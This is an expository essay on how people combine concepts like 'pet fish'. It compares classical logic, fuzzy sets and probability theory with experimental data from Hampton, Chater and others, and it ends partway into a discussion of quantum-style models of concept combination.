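# Concept Combination, Classical Logic and Probability, and the Case for a Contextual Account of Meaning

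## What do classical logic and classical probability say about combined concepts?

Concept combination means forming a new concept from two or more that a person already has. For example, "pet" and "fish" give "pet fish", and "red" and "triangle" give "red triangle". Psychologists, linguists and philosophers study it because people understand such phrases at once, even ones they have never met before, and seem to do so from the words alone. The simplest explanation, which comes from logic, is that a pet fish is anything that is both a pet and a fish. A person who knows which things are pets and which are fish would then need no further knowledge to pick out the pet fish.

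In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used the guppy, a small aquarium fish, to raise a difficulty about combined concepts. A guppy has little in common with typical pets, such as cats and dogs, or with typical fish, such as cod and trout. Yet it seems an excellent example of a pet fish. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used the example against the theory that concepts are prototypes, or summaries of a category's typical member, as the psychologist James Hampton recounts in *Compositionality and Concepts* (2017). Ordinary raters do not reliably share the intuition about guppies, but the example raises a general puzzle about how a thing can fit a combined concept better than it fits either part. Whether that conflicts with logic or probability theory depends on what "fit" means.

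### Extension and intension

In this literature, a concept is a person's mental representation of a category. Smith and Medin (1981) describe the traditional view, in which a concept summarizes a whole class, so the concept of a bird has no separate entries for the robin, the chicken and the family canary. Hampton (1998) points out that psychologists study the average person's concepts of fish and bird, which differ from the biologist's. These everyday concepts also change with the subject under discussion, and in a restaurant "fish" may include squid and oysters.

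Every concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to, and an intension, the set of properties by which people understand it. The extension of "triangle" is all triangles, and its intension is something like "closed plane figure with three angles". Hampton's *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* shows why both are needed, using an example in the spirit of the logician Gottlob Frege. A trilateral is a closed plane figure with three sides, so "triangle" and "trilateral" have the same extension. But their intensions differ, and a person who knows little geometry may know that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees without knowing that the same is true of a trilateral.

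Logicians often use "intension" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) explains that for the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, an intension fixes an extension for every possible situation, not only the actual one. By that definition, "triangle" and "trilateral" have the same intension, since no possible situation contains one without the other. This section uses the psychologist's notion, which draws finer distinctions.

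When two concepts combine in the classical way, the combined concept has a smaller extension and a larger intension than either concept alone. The extension of "green shirt" is the set of things that are both green and shirts. Its intension includes all the defining properties of green things and all those of shirts.

### Typicality and membership

A penguin is fully a bird. It is also a poor example of one: it does not fly, and it looks little like the robin or sparrow that comes to mind when someone says "bird". Typicality is the name for how good an example an item is, and membership is a matter of whether it belongs at all. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, writes the contrast as two lines of arithmetic. If M is degree of membership on a scale from 0 to 1, and T is typicality, then for the category "bird":

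M(robin) = M(penguin) = 1, but T(robin) > T(penguin).

Osherson and Smith concluded from such cases that judgments of typicality and membership rest on different psychological processes. They added that typicality has no upper limit. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red is a better example of "red apple" than of "apple", and if it is also round and shiny, it is a better example still of "round shiny red apple", but its membership in each concept is 1. Hampton disagrees about the processes, and proposes a threshold model in which both judgments depend on the item's similarity to the concept. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays near 0 for dissimilar items, rises through a borderline region and then levels off at 1. Judgments of 482 items in 17 categories followed roughly this pattern. Both sides accept that typicality and membership are separate measures, and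 that items can differ in one without differing in the other.

This partly resolves the guppy problem. Everyone agrees that a guppy is a fish and that a guppy kept in a child's bedroom is a pet. It is therefore a pet fish, with full membership in all three categories, which is consistent with set theory. Its typicality is odd, but set theory has no rule for typicality. A violation of the logical rule would require something that people accept as a pet fish while denying either that it is a pet or that it is a fish.

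Many items are less clear-cut than the penguin. People disagree about whether chess is a sport, and a single person may be unsure. Researchers record this with a membership weight, written μ(A) for a category A, which is either the share of people who say the item belongs to A or the average of their graded judgments. The same weight of 0.5 might come from a hundred people who are all undecided, or from fifty who are sure the item belongs and fifty who are sure it does not.

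### The rules for "and", "or" and "not"

Classical logic treats membership as all or nothing. An item belongs to "A and B" exactly when it belongs to both A and B. This is the Boolean rule, named after the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. An item belongs to "A or B" exactly when it belongs to at least one of them, and to "not A" exactly when it does not belong to A. It follows that nothing belongs to both A and "not A", and that everything belongs to one or the other.

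These rules have no place for a borderline case. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, proposed a version that does. His examples were starfish and bacteria, whose standing as animals is unclear to most people, and the numbers "much greater than 1", to which he suggested that 10 might belong to degree 0.2 and 100 to degree 0.95. A fuzzy set assigns every item such a grade between 0 and 1, and grades combine as follows:

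- μ(A and B) is the smaller of μ(A) and μ(B).
- μ(A or B) is the larger of μ(A) and μ(B).
- μ(not A) is 1 − μ(A).

When every grade is 0 or 1, the minimum and maximum rules are the same as the Boolean rules. Zadeh chose them because the minimum yields the largest fuzzy set contained in both A and B, and the maximum yields the smallest fuzzy set that contains both. He also defined other operations, including the product μ(A) × μ(B), which is never larger than the minimum. With graded membership, the laws of excluded middle and non-contradiction do not always hold. An item that belongs to A to degree 0.5 belongs to "A or not A" only to degree 0.5, and to "A and not A" to the same degree.

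Fuzzy logic therefore gives up much of classical logic, but under both the minimum rule and the product rule, an item still cannot belong to a conjunction more than it belongs to either part. This is a problem for a theorist who treats fuzzy grades as typicality. If a guppy gets 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, it can get at most 0.4 as a pet fish, yet intuitively it is more typical as a pet fish than as either a pet or a fish. The problem does not arise if the grades measure membership, because all three grades are then 1.

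### Kolmogorov's axioms and three consequences

Zadeh insisted that fuzzy grades have nothing to do with statistics. A membership weight that is a share of respondents, however, is a statistic, and the natural theory for it is classical probability. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English version of a German monograph of 1933, starts from a single set containing every elementary outcome that could occur. An event is a subset of that set: in two tosses of a coin, "the same face twice" is the subset made up of heads-heads and tails-tails. Combining events with "and", "or" and "not" yields further events in the same set. The probabilities themselves then obey three conditions:

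- The probability of an event is never negative.
- The probability that some outcome in the whole set occurs is 1.
- If two events have no outcome in common, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

Kolmogorov justified these axioms by counting. If an experiment is repeated n times and an event occurs m times, the event's probability should be close to m/n. This ratio cannot be negative, it equals 1 for an event that occurs every time, and when two events never occur together, their counts add. The same argument applies to people answering a question, with respondents in place of repetitions. The mathematics does not require chance, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists mass, length and area among the quantities that satisfy the axioms when the total is scaled to 1.

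Three consequences do most of the work in the study of combined concepts, and each takes only a line or two to prove.

A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. Event A divides into the portion inside B and the portion outside B. These do not overlap, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). By the same reasoning, it cannot exceed P(B).

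The probability of a disjunction, "A or B", is never more than P(A) + P(B) and never less than P(A) or P(B) alone. The disjunction divides into A and the portion of B outside A, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The second term is at most P(B), because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. It is also at least 0, so the disjunction is at least as probable as A and, by symmetry, as B. The exact value is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the overlap twice. With a fair die, the chance of "odd or less than 4" is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, or 2/3.

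The law of total probability concerns conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided that P(B) is not 0. If B may or may not hold, then

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

The law can be proved by replacing each product with the conjunction it equals, which gives the division of A into two portions from the first proof. The law extends to any number of cases that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The overall probability of A is an average of its probabilities in the separate cases, weighted by how likely each case is, so it can never be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest.

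### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people say whether darts is a sport and whether it is a game. The counts are invented.

| | Call darts a game | Do not call it a game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call darts a sport | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Do not call it a sport | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Each person falls in exactly one of the four inner cells, and the three rules follow from that. If everyone applies the Boolean rule, 60 people will call darts "a sport which is a game", fewer than the 65 who call it a sport and the 80 who call it a game. For "a sport or a game", the total is 60 + 5 + 20 = 85, which is more than either 65 or 80 but less than their sum, 145. Of the 80 people who call darts a game, 60 also call it a sport (0.75), as do 5 of the 20 who do not call it a game (0.25). The law of total probability then gives 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65, which matches the proportion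 who call darts a sport.

The fuzzy rules give slightly different answers: 0.65 for the conjunction and 0.80 for the disjunction, where the counts give 0.60 and 0.85. They differ because the fuzzy rules compute the weight of a combination from the two separate weights alone, while in probability theory those weights do not fully determine the weight of the combination. If the four cells held 50, 15, 30 and 5 people, darts would still be a sport for 65 people and a game for 80, but both for only 50.

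Now suppose that 70 of the 100 people had accepted darts as a sport which is a game. Only 65 call it a sport, so at least five people accepted it as a sport which is a game but not as a sport. No set of numbers in the four cells can produce that result. If three separate groups had answered the three questions, nobody would have contradicted themselves, but the result would still be a problem once chance differences between the groups had been ruled out. Hampton found many answers of this kind in his experiments.

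### Compositionality and the case of "red triangle"

The expectation that people will follow the Boolean rule comes partly from logic and partly from compositionality, the principle that the meanings of a complex expression's parts, and the way they are combined, determine the meaning of the whole. The main argument for compositionality is that people understand an apparently endless supply of new phrases, and that someone who understands a few phrases can usually understand rearrangements of their parts. Both facts would be hard to explain if people had to learn the meaning of each phrase separately.

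For "red triangle", set intersection looked like the obvious way to apply the principle. Each word corresponds to a set, and the phrase corresponds to their overlap, which is determined by the two sets alone. Intersection also supports the right inferences, since whatever is a red triangle is red and is a triangle. It can be repeated any number of times for longer phrases, such as "red equilateral triangle".

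Compositionality by itself requires much less than intersection. In *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, the linguist Barbara Partee (2007) states it as the requirement that the meaning of the whole be a function of the meanings of the parts and of their syntactic combination. Intersection is only one such function, so a phrase can be compositional without naming the overlap of two sets. Whether natural languages meet even this weaker requirement has long been disputed.

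### Combinations that never were intersections

Many phrases clearly do not name an overlap. The Boolean rule does not apply to them, so they are not evidence against it. Partee sets out the usual classification of adjectives, which sorts them by how the things named by the whole phrase relate to the things named by the noun.

| Class of adjective | What the phrase names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
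| Intersective | The overlap of the adjective's set and the noun's set | carnivorous, rectangular, French |
| Subsective but not intersective | Always part of the noun's set, but not an overlap with a fixed set | skillful, typical, good |
| Privative | Nothing that is in the noun's set | counterfeit, fictitious |
| Plain nonsubsective | Things that may or may not be in the noun's set | alleged, potential |

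"Skillful" is not intersective because skill is always skill at something. If Francis is a skillful surgeon and also plays the violin, it does not follow that Francis is a skillful violinist. Even if the surgeons and violinists in a town were the same people, the skillful surgeons and the skillful violinists might be different people, so the extension of the noun does not determine the extension of the phrase.

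"Small elephant" looks similar, but the noun may only be supplying a standard of comparison. A small elephant is enormous beside a large ant, so there is no fixed set of small things to overlap with the elephants. Other parts of the context can also supply the standard. Partee compares a "really tall snowman" built by a two-year-old with one built by linguistics students, where the expected height differs even though the noun is the same. On this view, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Kamp, "tall" and "small" are intersective once the context has set the standard. Either way, a person who calls an animal a small elephant but denies that it is a small thing has not broken the rule for "and", because the standard of smallness has changed between the two judgments.

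Partee doubts even that a fake gun is not a gun, the assumption that seems to put "fake gun" at the far end of the scale. People ask "Is that gun real or fake?", which would make no sense if "gun" covered only real ones. She proposes that a word like "fake" makes hearers stretch the noun to include imitations, so that fake guns are an ordinary subset of guns in this wider sense. Part of her evidence comes from Polish, where speakers can separate certain adjectives from their nouns and put them at opposite ends of the sentence. They can do this with the words for "counterfeit" and "fictitious", as they can with those for "pretty" and "skillful", but not with the words for "alleged" and "potential". If she is right, "fake" changes what the noun covers, which again makes "fake gun" useless as a test of intersection.

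Pairs of nouns need care for a different reason. A traffic cop is not both traffic and a cop, and a bottle opener is not a bottle. The hearer has to supply a connection, such as "directs" or "opens", and it can run in either direction. Hampton contrasts a mountain deer, a deer found on mountains, with a deer mountain, a mountain with deer on it. Sometimes the first noun contributes only a conspicuous property, as in "zebra mussel", a mussel with stripes.

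"Pet bird" has the same grammatical form as "traffic cop", but unlike "traffic cop" it seems to name an intersection, because a pet bird is both a pet and a bird. Only phrases of this sort could provide evidence against the Boolean rule, and Kamp and Partee argued in 1995 that debates about prototypes and adjectives should keep to intersective cases for that reason. Hampton used relative clauses, such as "pets which are birds" and "sports which are games", to minimize the chance of a hidden connection between the nouns. If such a phrase names the overlap of two sets, people should say an item fits the phrase only when they say it belongs to both categories, and "games which are sports" should cover the same activities as "sports which are games".

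## How do people judge membership in combined categories?

The guppy effect occurs when an item is more typical of a combined concept than of either part. It is named after the example that Osherson and Smith used in 1981 against Zadeh's minimum rule. Whether people also break the Boolean rule when they decide what belongs in a combined category is a separate question that needed a different kind of experiment.

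### Testing the guppy effect

Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, admitted that the previous year's argument rested only on their own intuitions. They also suspected that the effect depended on how the two concepts were related. For example, being brown counts against being an apple, being red counts in favor, and being unsliced makes little difference. To test this, they showed pictures of 48 objects to three groups of 20 people. On a ten-point scale, one group rated how well each object fitted an adjective, another how well it fitted a noun, and the third how well it fitted the two together. For objects that had the property the adjective named, the mean ratings were as follows.

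| Relation of adjective to noun | Adjective alone | Noun alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("unsliced apple") | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| Counts in favor ("red apple") | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| Counts against ("brown apple") | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

The minimum rule fails in every row, and in the last row it is off by about half the length of the scale. Multiplying the two ratings would do worse, because the product is even lower than the minimum, and averaging them also fails. Ratings for mismatched pictures, such as a brown apple rated as a "red apple", were so close to zero that they could hardly have exposed a failure of the minimum rule, though they seemed to fit it. Smith and Osherson attributed this apparent fit to their choice of pictures.

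The evidence for the effect is weaker for the guppy than for the brown apple. Hampton (2014), in *Conceptual combination*, points out that Gert Storms and colleagues later tested a large number of conjunctions and found the effect for a significant number of items, but not for the guppy.

None of this conflicts with set theory, because a brown apple is fully an apple and fully brown. Smith and Osherson held that membership, unlike typicality, depends on a concept's core definition and so should follow the logical rules.

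### Sports which are games

In an experiment published in 1988, Hampton used a list of 43 recreational activities. Some were both sports and games, some were only one, and some were neither. He asked 36 people whether each activity was a sport and whether it was a game. In a later session, the same people said which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports".

The participants' answers did not follow the Boolean rule. When people had called an activity a game but not a sport, they still put it in the combined category 25% of the time. When they had called it a sport but not a game, they did so 54% of the time. Including an item in a conjunction after excluding it from one of the parts is called overextension. For example, Hampton (1996) reports in *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories* that most of the people who had called chess a game but not a sport later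 included it among the sports which are games. Underextension, which is leaving an item out of the conjunction after accepting it in both parts, happened 11% of the time.

Overextension may have occurred because people like to say "yes" about as often as "no". Only about a quarter of the listed activities belonged in both categories, so someone with that habit would have to accept some doubtful cases. Hampton therefore changed the list for the second session so that about half the items should belong. The rate of overextension for the remaining items stayed the same. He found overextension again with six other pairs of categories, including pets which are birds and dwellings which are buildings.

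### People who change their minds

A more serious worry was that people are inconsistent even about single categories. In *Natural categories* (1978), the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg had 30 students judge 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. The students were consistent about clear members and non-members but often changed their answers about intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture. Someone who says in the first week that chess is not a sport may decide in the second week that it is, and so accept it as a sport which is a game. This looks like overextension, even though the person followed the Boolean rule each time.

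Hampton had allowed for this by estimating how often people remembered their earlier answers. Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, found a test that doesn't need this estimate. If people follow the Boolean rule and merely change their minds, overextensions and underextensions should be equally common.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people judge an item in two sessions. Each time, each person has a 60% chance of calling it a sport and an independent 80% chance of calling it a game, and nobody remembers their earlier answers. About 48 people will accept it as both in each session. Since the total does not change, the number who drop out of this group between sessions must equal the number who join it, about 25 each way. Those who drop out have underextended the conjunction, and those who join have overextended it. If people remember some of their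 answers, fewer switch, but the two numbers remain equal. Chater and colleagues proved this algebraically for any rate of remembering and any chance of saying "sport" or "game".

The prediction is about numbers of answers, but Hampton's 25%, 54% and 11% are shares of three different groups of judgments, so comparing them does not show whether the prediction is right.

Chater and colleagues also objected to Hampton's rating scale. People rated each item from −3 to +3, with a plus sign for members and a minus sign for non-members. The size of the number showed how typical a member was, or how unrelated a non-member was, so a non-member could never score higher than a member. A person who knows that a tomato is a fruit, but finds it a more typical vegetable than a yam, cannot record both opinions on this scale. Having to rate typicality might also lead people to judge membership by resemblance,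 which is what the dispute is about.

Chater and colleagues first repeated one of Hampton's experiments, using his scale and his six pairs of categories with 16 items each. The two sessions were a week apart. In their next experiment, people answered only "yes" or "no", and a control group judged the single categories again in the second session instead of the combined ones. The experimenters applied the Boolean rule to the control group's second set of answers. If someone had called snooker both a sport and a game in the first week, but only a game in the second, they counted this as an underextension. This showed how many inconsistencies arise from forgetting and second thoughts alone.

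A third experiment addressed the possibility that people had been given too few answers to choose from. A person might put chess among the sports which are games only to distinguish it from something like watching television, which is neither. This time, people could choose between "a game which is also a sport", "just a game", "just a sport" and "neither a game nor a sport". Each row of the table below gives the results for eight people.

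| Second session | Overextended | Underextended |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the combined category on Hampton's scale | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Answered "yes" or "no" to the combined category | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Control group: answered "yes" or "no" to each single category again | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Chose between four answers | 10.0% | 3.4% |

The control group's two figures were close, as expected from the argument, and did not differ statistically significantly. In the other groups, overextensions were about three to five times as common as underextensions. Changes of mind therefore seem to explain some of the overextension, but less than half. The rating scale may have added a little, since overextension was most common when people used it, but people also overextended without it.

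The argument for equal numbers assumes that people are equally inclined to say "yes" in both sessions. Hampton suggested to Chater and colleagues that this might be false, because a person who has just called something a vehicle might be less willing to call it a machine as well, but would not be reluctant to apply the combined phrase. Their first experiment showed a small difference of this kind: people said "yes" to 58.6% of items when they judged a category first and to 54.2% when they judged it second. The other experiments showed no significant difference, yet overextension persisted.

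Eight people per group is a very small sample. The significance tests for the "yes" or "no" experiment also used total counts of answers, even though each person's 96 answers are not independent of each other. But in the first experiment, all eight people overextended more often than they underextended, so the pattern did not come from one or two unusual people.

### Compensation

Chater and colleagues proposed that people become more lenient as the number of requirements grows. A director casting a play may want a tall, handsome, blond man with a Scottish accent and a good memory. Few such men exist, so the director settles for one with sandy hair and average height. People looking for a house make similar compromises, and they often stretch the meaning of a requirement instead of admitting that the house fails it. Chater and colleagues' compensation hypothesis holds that a good fit in one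 respect makes up for a slight mismatch in another. It predicts more overextension with three categories than with two.

The experimenters tested it with 36 people in three groups of 12. In the first session, everyone judged items against single categories, such as food, plant and flavoring. In the second, one group judged the three categories separately again, another judged two of them together and the third separately, and the last judged all three together. They used the Boolean rule to combine any answers people had given separately.

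That step was needed to make the comparison fair. Suppose someone first calls a hammer a tool but not a weapon, and later decides that it is a weapon too. If the experimenters had looked only at "a tool and a weapon", this change of mind would have counted as an overextension. With "a tool, a weapon, and farm equipment", it would not have counted as one if the person still did not consider a hammer farm equipment. Because the experimenters considered all three categories in every group, people who followed the Boolean rule should have produced the same number of overextensions in each group.

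The group that judged the categories separately made 34 overextensions, the group that judged two together made 53, and the group that judged all three together made 117. Underextensions did not increase, numbering 32, 19 and 27 respectively. The compensation hypothesis predicts this pattern, but other theories in which people judge a combination by overall resemblance could predict it too. Chater and colleagues considered their proposal compatible with Hampton's theory, the composite prototype model, in which people pool the properties of the two concepts.

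The effect also varied a good deal between categories. In the triple "bird, pet, predator", there were 22 cases of people accepting an item they had not called a pet, but none of people accepting an item they had not called a bird. Chater and colleagues thought this understandable, because people tend to see being a bird as all or nothing. They were more puzzled that people never overextended luxuries either, since people seem to have flexible ideas of what counts as a luxury.

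Chater and colleagues concluded that each concept in a combination acts as a context for the other. The word "pet" affects which fish people think of, much as standing in a pet shop would. How loosely people apply a category depends on what they know about the situation. An Edinburgh audience would not accept an Irish accent in a Scottish role, but an audience in Japan might.

### "Or"

If people compensate in this way, their judgments of a combination should tend to fall between their judgments of its parts. An in-between judgment is too high for "and" and too low for "or", where an item that belongs to either category belongs to the combination.

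Hampton (1988), in *Disjunction of natural concepts*, tested eight disjunctions, such as "hobbies or games" and "fruits or vegetables", with 24 items for each. In his first experiment, 40 students at Stanford University judged whether the items belonged to each separate category and, a week later, to the disjunction. They excluded from the disjunction 17% of the items they had placed in exactly one of the two categories, although changes of mind should have produced only about 8%. They also excluded 5% of the items they had placed in both, compared with an expected 1%.

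His second experiment used a different group for each question, so nobody's earlier answers could affect their later ones. Six of the eight disjunctions were again underextended overall. For example, 90% of one group called a refrigerator a house furnishing and 70% of another called it furniture, but only 58% accepted it as "house furnishings or furniture".

"Fruits or vegetables" showed the opposite pattern. Nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half called it a vegetable, yet 90% said it belonged to "fruits or vegetables". Hampton suggested that people took the phrase to mean fresh produce in general, which includes mushrooms. He attributed the underextensions to a narrowing of meaning. "Household appliance" by itself covers machines throughout the house, but "household appliances or kitchen utensils" makes people think of the kitchen. Consistent with this, 80% called an electric toothbrush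 a household appliance, but only 55% accepted it in the disjunction.

The mushroom example is weaker evidence against logic than it looks. One of Hampton's participants, unwilling to commit to either category alone, said of a doubtful item that "it is certainly in one or the other". A person can reasonably be sure that a disjunction is true but unsure which half is true, and may then answer "no" to each half. The refrigerator example is harder to explain this way, because anyone who calls a refrigerator a house furnishing already has sufficient reason to accept the disjunction.

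The individual figures are also rough. In this experiment, 10 people judged each single category and 20 judged each disjunction, so the 50% for mushrooms as vegetables represents five people. Mushrooms also showed the largest overextension among the 192 items, and extreme results from small groups tend to be partly due to chance. The general underextension of disjunctions does not depend on any one item.

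### "Not", dominance and word order

Hampton (1997), in *Conceptual Combination*, also tested combinations with negation. He divided 120 Stanford students into six groups of 20. For each of six pairs of categories, one group judged, for example, which items were tools and another judged which were weapons. Two more groups judged "tools which are weapons" and "weapons which are tools", and the last two judged "tools which are not weapons" and "weapons which are not tools". Each person saw only one version, so the order of the questions could not have caused the results.

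People overextended both kinds of combination. The table gives some of the largest differences. Its last column shows the highest share possible if everyone follows the Boolean rule and the groups hold the same opinions.

| Item | Judged separately | Judged in combination | Boolean maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Tool 5%, weapon 100% | Both tool and weapon: 56% | 5% |
| Lawn mower | Machine 100%, vehicle 15% | Both machine and vehicle: 67% | 15% |
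| Cave | Building 5%, dwelling 94% | Both building and dwelling: 59% | 5% |
| Igloo | Dwelling 100%, building 75% | Dwelling which is not a building: 84% | 25% |
| Television | Household appliance 90%, furniture 75% | Household appliance which is not furniture: 89% | 25% |

On average, the share who accepted an item exceeded the Boolean maximum by about 10 percentage points for ordinary conjunctions and 14 for negated ones. In 12% of cases, a majority of one group accepted an item as an A which is a B, while a majority of another accepted it as an A which is not a B. Groups nearly contradicted each other about a tree house. In one group, 80% called it a building, and in another, at least 89% called it a dwelling which is not a building.

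These people may have been using words differently rather than reasoning badly. Hampton noticed that "vehicle" by itself can suggest something mechanical, but in "vehicles which are not machines" it seems to cover any means of transport. That would explain why so many people accepted a dog sled as a vehicle that is not a machine.

The 1997 experiment also confirmed two other departures from set intersection. In an intersection, both sets matter equally and their order is irrelevant. But in all six pairs, one category influenced the combined judgment more than the other, which Hampton calls dominance. For instance, sports dominated games, and birds dominated pets. Word order also mattered in ordinary conjunctions, where a category had more influence when it came after "which are".

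Vehicles and machines show both effects. For "machines which are vehicles", each extra point an item scored as a vehicle added 0.76 to its predicted score in the combination, and each extra point as a machine added 0.46. For "vehicles which are machines", the figures were 0.64 for vehicle and 0.65 for machine. Reversing the phrase gave "machine" more weight, but only about as much as "vehicle", the dominant category. In negated conjunctions, coming second gave no advantage, and dominance was clear only for the category that came first.

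Hampton ran these analyses on the full ratings and again on only whether people had accepted or rejected each item, and the results were very similar. This is evidence against Smith and Osherson's view that typicality judgments depart from logic while membership judgments follow it.

### Larger studies and other materials

Storms and colleagues collected membership judgments for a much wider range of concepts, with 50 conjunctions and 30 items in each, and again asked different people the different questions. Hampton analyzed their data and found that people overextended 82% of the conjunctions on balance and underextended only 4%. Only 6% of items had higher membership in the combination than in both of its parts, so the membership version of the guppy effect is much rarer than ordinary overextension.

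Some of the overextension in comparisons between groups must come from small samples. When two shares are uncertain, the smaller estimate tends to fall below the smaller true share, which is the limit for the conjunction, so conjunctions seem to exceed that limit more often than they do. Hampton has called for larger samples and warned against treating his early ratings like readings from a physical instrument. He also cautioned that any mathematical model of the data must keep typicality and membership separate. Sampling error alone would not explain why Chater and colleagues found a difference between people who judged combinations and a control group who did not.

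The effect also occurs when the items are pictures rather than words. The word "chess" covers many occasions, from a friendly match to a world championship, so people might picture one when asked about sports and another when asked about games. Hampton removed that possibility by using pictures. Some were shapes between an H and an A, in colors between blue and green, which people judged by letter, by color and then by both together, as in "green H". Others were cartoon faces that varied in how happy and how intelligent they looked. People overextended both kinds of combination, faces more than letters. In 2017, Hampton described the failure of the Boolean rule as easy to replicate across subjects and ways of phrasing a conjunction, and counted a 2015 study by Jönsson among the replications.

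## When do such judgments rule out a single classical probability model?

Zadeh's minimum rule requires an exact value for a conjunction, while classical probability allows a range. In the invented example about darts, 65 of 100 people called it a sport and 80 called it a game, so the number who called it both could have been anything from 45 to 65. Membership weights conflict with classical probability only when they fall outside such a range.

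### The conditions for "and" and "or"

The physicist Diederik Aerts leads a research group in Brussels that applies the mathematics of quantum theory to concepts. Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2016), in *Context and Interference Effects in the Combinations of Natural Concepts*, give exact conditions for three weights. The weights for A, B and "A and B" fit a single classical space if and only if:

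- μ(A and B) is at most the smaller of μ(A) and μ(B).
- μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A and B) is at most 1.

The weight for the conjunction can't exceed the smaller of the two individual weights, and the other condition sets a minimum for it. If 90% of people accept an item as an A and 90% accept it as a B, at least 80% must accept it as both, because 10% rejected each, so at most 20% rejected one or the other.

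Kolmogorov's axioms imply that the weight of a disjunction, μ(A or B), is at least the larger of μ(A) and μ(B) and at most their sum, as shown earlier.

We can use a four-cell table to prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient. Given a = μ(A), b = μ(B) and c = μ(A and B), we can find the rest of the table by subtraction.

| | In B | Not in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | c | a − c | a |
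| Not in A | b − c | 1 − a − b + c | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

In a classical model no cell can be negative. The cells a − c and b − c are non-negative exactly when c is no higher than the ceiling, and the bottom right cell is non-negative exactly when c is no lower than the floor. So any weights that come from a classical model meet both conditions. Conversely, if the weights meet both conditions, the four cells are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a classical probability space with four elementary outcomes, in which A is the top row and B is the left column.

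For a disjunction with weight d, the overlap of A and B must be a + b − d. The other cells are d − b for A alone, d − a for B alone and 1 − d for neither. The overlap is negative if d is greater than a + b, and at least one of the cells for A alone and B alone is negative if d is less than a or b.

In Hampton's data, mushroom had membership weights of 0 as a fruit, 0.5 as a vegetable and 0.9 as "fruits or vegetables". In a classical model, the overlap between the two categories would have to be 0 + 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which is impossible because a probability can't be negative. Refrigerator also rules out a classical model, because its weight for the disjunction was 0.58, lower than its weights for the two separate categories, 0.9 and 0.7. A disjunction can't be less probable than either of its parts.

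Mint is an example of an overextended conjunction. Aerts and colleagues take its weights from Hampton's data: 0.87 as a food, 0.81 as a plant and 0.90 as both. A classical probability table would have to assign −0.03 to "food but not plant" and −0.09 to "plant but not food", but probabilities can't be negative. In a group of 40 people, 0.09 corresponds to fewer than four people, so the violation may be due to chance.

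Weights can meet the conditions even when many people break the Boolean rule, because opposite errors can cancel out. If ten people overextend a conjunction and ten others underextend it, its weight is the same as if nobody had done either.

### Boole's conditions and Pitowsky's polytopes

Conditions of this kind are much older than the psychology of concepts. In the nineteenth century, Boole asked how logical connections between events limit their frequencies. He called these numerical limits "conditions of possible experience", because no set of observed cases could break them. The philosopher of science Itamar Pitowsky later gave them a geometric form, which Abramsky (2020) describes in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*.

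Treat the weights for A, B and "A and B" as the three coordinates of a point in a cube. A person who gives definite answers and follows the Boolean rule can answer in only four ways, which are the rows of a truth table:

- (0, 0, 0) for neither
- (1, 0, 0) for A alone
- (0, 1, 0) for B alone
- (1, 1, 1) for both

These are four corners of the cube. A group's weights are averages of its members' answers, so the group's point must lie in the tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) that has these corners. The tetrahedron fills one sixth of the cube. On each face, one cell of the table is zero. Mint's point lies outside the tetrahedron, beyond two of its faces.

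With more events, the solid has more dimensions and more corners. The general name for such a solid is a polytope. Pitowsky proved that a set of weights has a classical model exactly when its point lies in the polytope. Checking this for two concepts takes a few subtractions. For n concepts the polytope has 2ⁿ corners, and Pitowsky showed that the general problem, with the conjunctions of all pairs included, is NP-complete, so no known method stays efficient as n grows.

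Abramsky and the physicist Lucien Hardy found a more direct way to derive the limits. If m statements cannot all be true together, their probabilities add up to at most m − 1. This is because the sum of the probabilities equals the average number of true statements, and at most m − 1 can be true in any one case.

This rule yields all the conditions above. For example, "A or B", "not A" and "not B" cannot all be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. For the mushroom they are 0.9, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 2.4. The ceiling for conjunctions follows because "A and B" contradicts "not A". Physicists use inequalities of the same family, called Bell inequalities, to study pairs of measurements on particles.

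### Asking about all four cells

With only three weights, most cells in the table have to be calculated. In *Quantum structure of negation and conjunction in human thought*, Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015) instead asked people about every cell. They recruited 40 colleagues and friends and used four pairs of categories from Hampton's work on disjunctions, with 24 items for each pair. The pairs were home furnishing and furniture, spices and herbs, pets and farmyard animals, and fruits and vegetables.

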